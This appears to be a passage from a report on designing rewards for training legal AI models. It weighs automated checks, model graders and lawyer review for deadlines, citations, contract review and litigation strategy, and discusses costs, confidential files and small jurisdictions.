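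The best division of labour depends on how much of the task has a settled answer:

| Task | Program | Model grader | Lawyers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calculating a deadline | Computes the date and compares it | Little or nothing | Write and check the rule and the test cases |
| Checking citations | Looks up the source and searches for quotations | Decides whether the source supports the claim | Regrade a sample, especially of accepted citations |
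| Reviewing contracts with planted issues | Checks files and sums | Marks the rubric's criteria | Plant the issues, write the rubric, audit the grades |
| Advising on litigation strategy | Checks dates and citations | Compares factual claims with the case file | Compare whole memoranda |

**Deadlines.** A program can give all 15,232 rewards, so lawyers should spend nearly all their time on the rule. A mistake in the rule corrupts every reward, so a second lawyer's review is worth paying for. The test cases have to include ordinary dates, because the weekend and short-month cases in the German example hid the missing day. Lawyers should decide in advance when the period starts, and the trainer should leave out prompts where the start is open to dispute.

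For citations, the cheapest check should come first, as in the Thai reward in *Can Group Relative Policy Optimization Improve Thai Legal Reasoning and Question Answering?* (2025). With case law, a program could look up each citation in a database and pass only the confirmed ones to the model grader. A citation missing from the database may still be real, so it is safest to leave it out of the reward and have a lawyer check a sample of the missing ones. Lawyers should focus on citations that the grader accepted, since a false acceptance trains the policy to misuse authorities.

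The case for rubrics is strongest in contract review, because the people who plant the issues know the answers and the policy can attempt the same folder many times. A lawyer should still read findings that match no criterion, because some will be real problems that the builders created by accident. Sending a lawyer every output on which two model graders disagree could become expensive. If they disagreed on 5% of the outputs, the lawyer would have 762 to review, which would take about 190 hours. Nagl mentions a calculus examination in which people had to grade about 70% of the items to reach human accuracy, and at that rate a lawyer would need 2,666 hours.

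Running the agent may cost more than grading its work with a model. On Vals AI's leaderboard, an attempt at one of Harvey's tasks cost $10.55 with Gemini 4 Argon and $0.12 with Muse Ember. At those prices, 15,232 attempts would cost about $161,000 with Gemini 4 Argon or $1,800 with Muse Ember. A developer training its own model would pay for computing rather than retail prices.

Rubrics work worst for litigation strategy, because deciding whether to settle or which argument to put first depends on judgment about the whole case. According to Nagl, when the lawyers in JudgmentBench compared pairs of answers, their rankings correlated 0.91 with the intended order of quality, while their rubric scores correlated only 0.15. GPT-5.4 reached 0.38 with pairs and 0.20 with rubrics. The answers' quality levels were artificial, which may have made the pairs unusually easy for lawyers to rank, but GPT-5.4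 ranked the same material much less accurately.

Lawyers cannot supply such comparisons for every step. A group of eight outputs makes 28 pairs, which would take seven hours to compare at 15 minutes a pair, and the run had 1,904 groups. Lawyers' time is better spent comparing versions of the policy. In 25 hours, they could compare 100 pairs of memoranda, each pair containing one from the current version and one from an earlier version. If they preferred the current version in 65 pairs, chance would be an unlikely explanation. The rewards during training would then cover only what machines can check, and the lawyers' preferences would determine which version to keep.

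### Confidential files and small jurisdictions

Strategy is also the task with the least usable data. Real advice on whether to settle is among the most confidential material that lawyers write, so outside graders are poorly suited to working with it. Mercor promises in one of its listings for general research work, *Generalist (Must own MacBook)*, that contractors will have no access to confidential or proprietary information. A law firm could have its own lawyers grade outputs based on its files, but it would need to be sure that its clients permit this and that the trained model cannot reveal their secrets. Other trainers have to rely on invented cases, or on published judgments and court filings, which rarely contain the advice a client received. Even examination answers are personal data in the European Union, so a university needs a legal basis for sending them to a model provider.

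Small jurisdictions are short of people as well as documents. Fortune (2026) reports that Mercor hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and that 80% were based in the United States, which leaves about 6,000 in the rest of the world, across all professions. Malta would need almost as many rubrics as Germany to cover the same legal subjects, but it has far fewer lawyers to write them and far fewer users to share the cost. Graders borrowed from a larger neighbour may reward answers that follow their own country's law.

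The shortage of experts limits automated checks less. If a small country publishes its statutes in numbered sections, a program can check whether a cited section exists as easily as it can for a large country, and one lawyer can write the rule for a common deadline. Grading for a small jurisdiction could therefore start with automated checks of deadlines and citations, leaving the few expert lawyers who practise there to write a modest set of rubrics and carry out regular audits.
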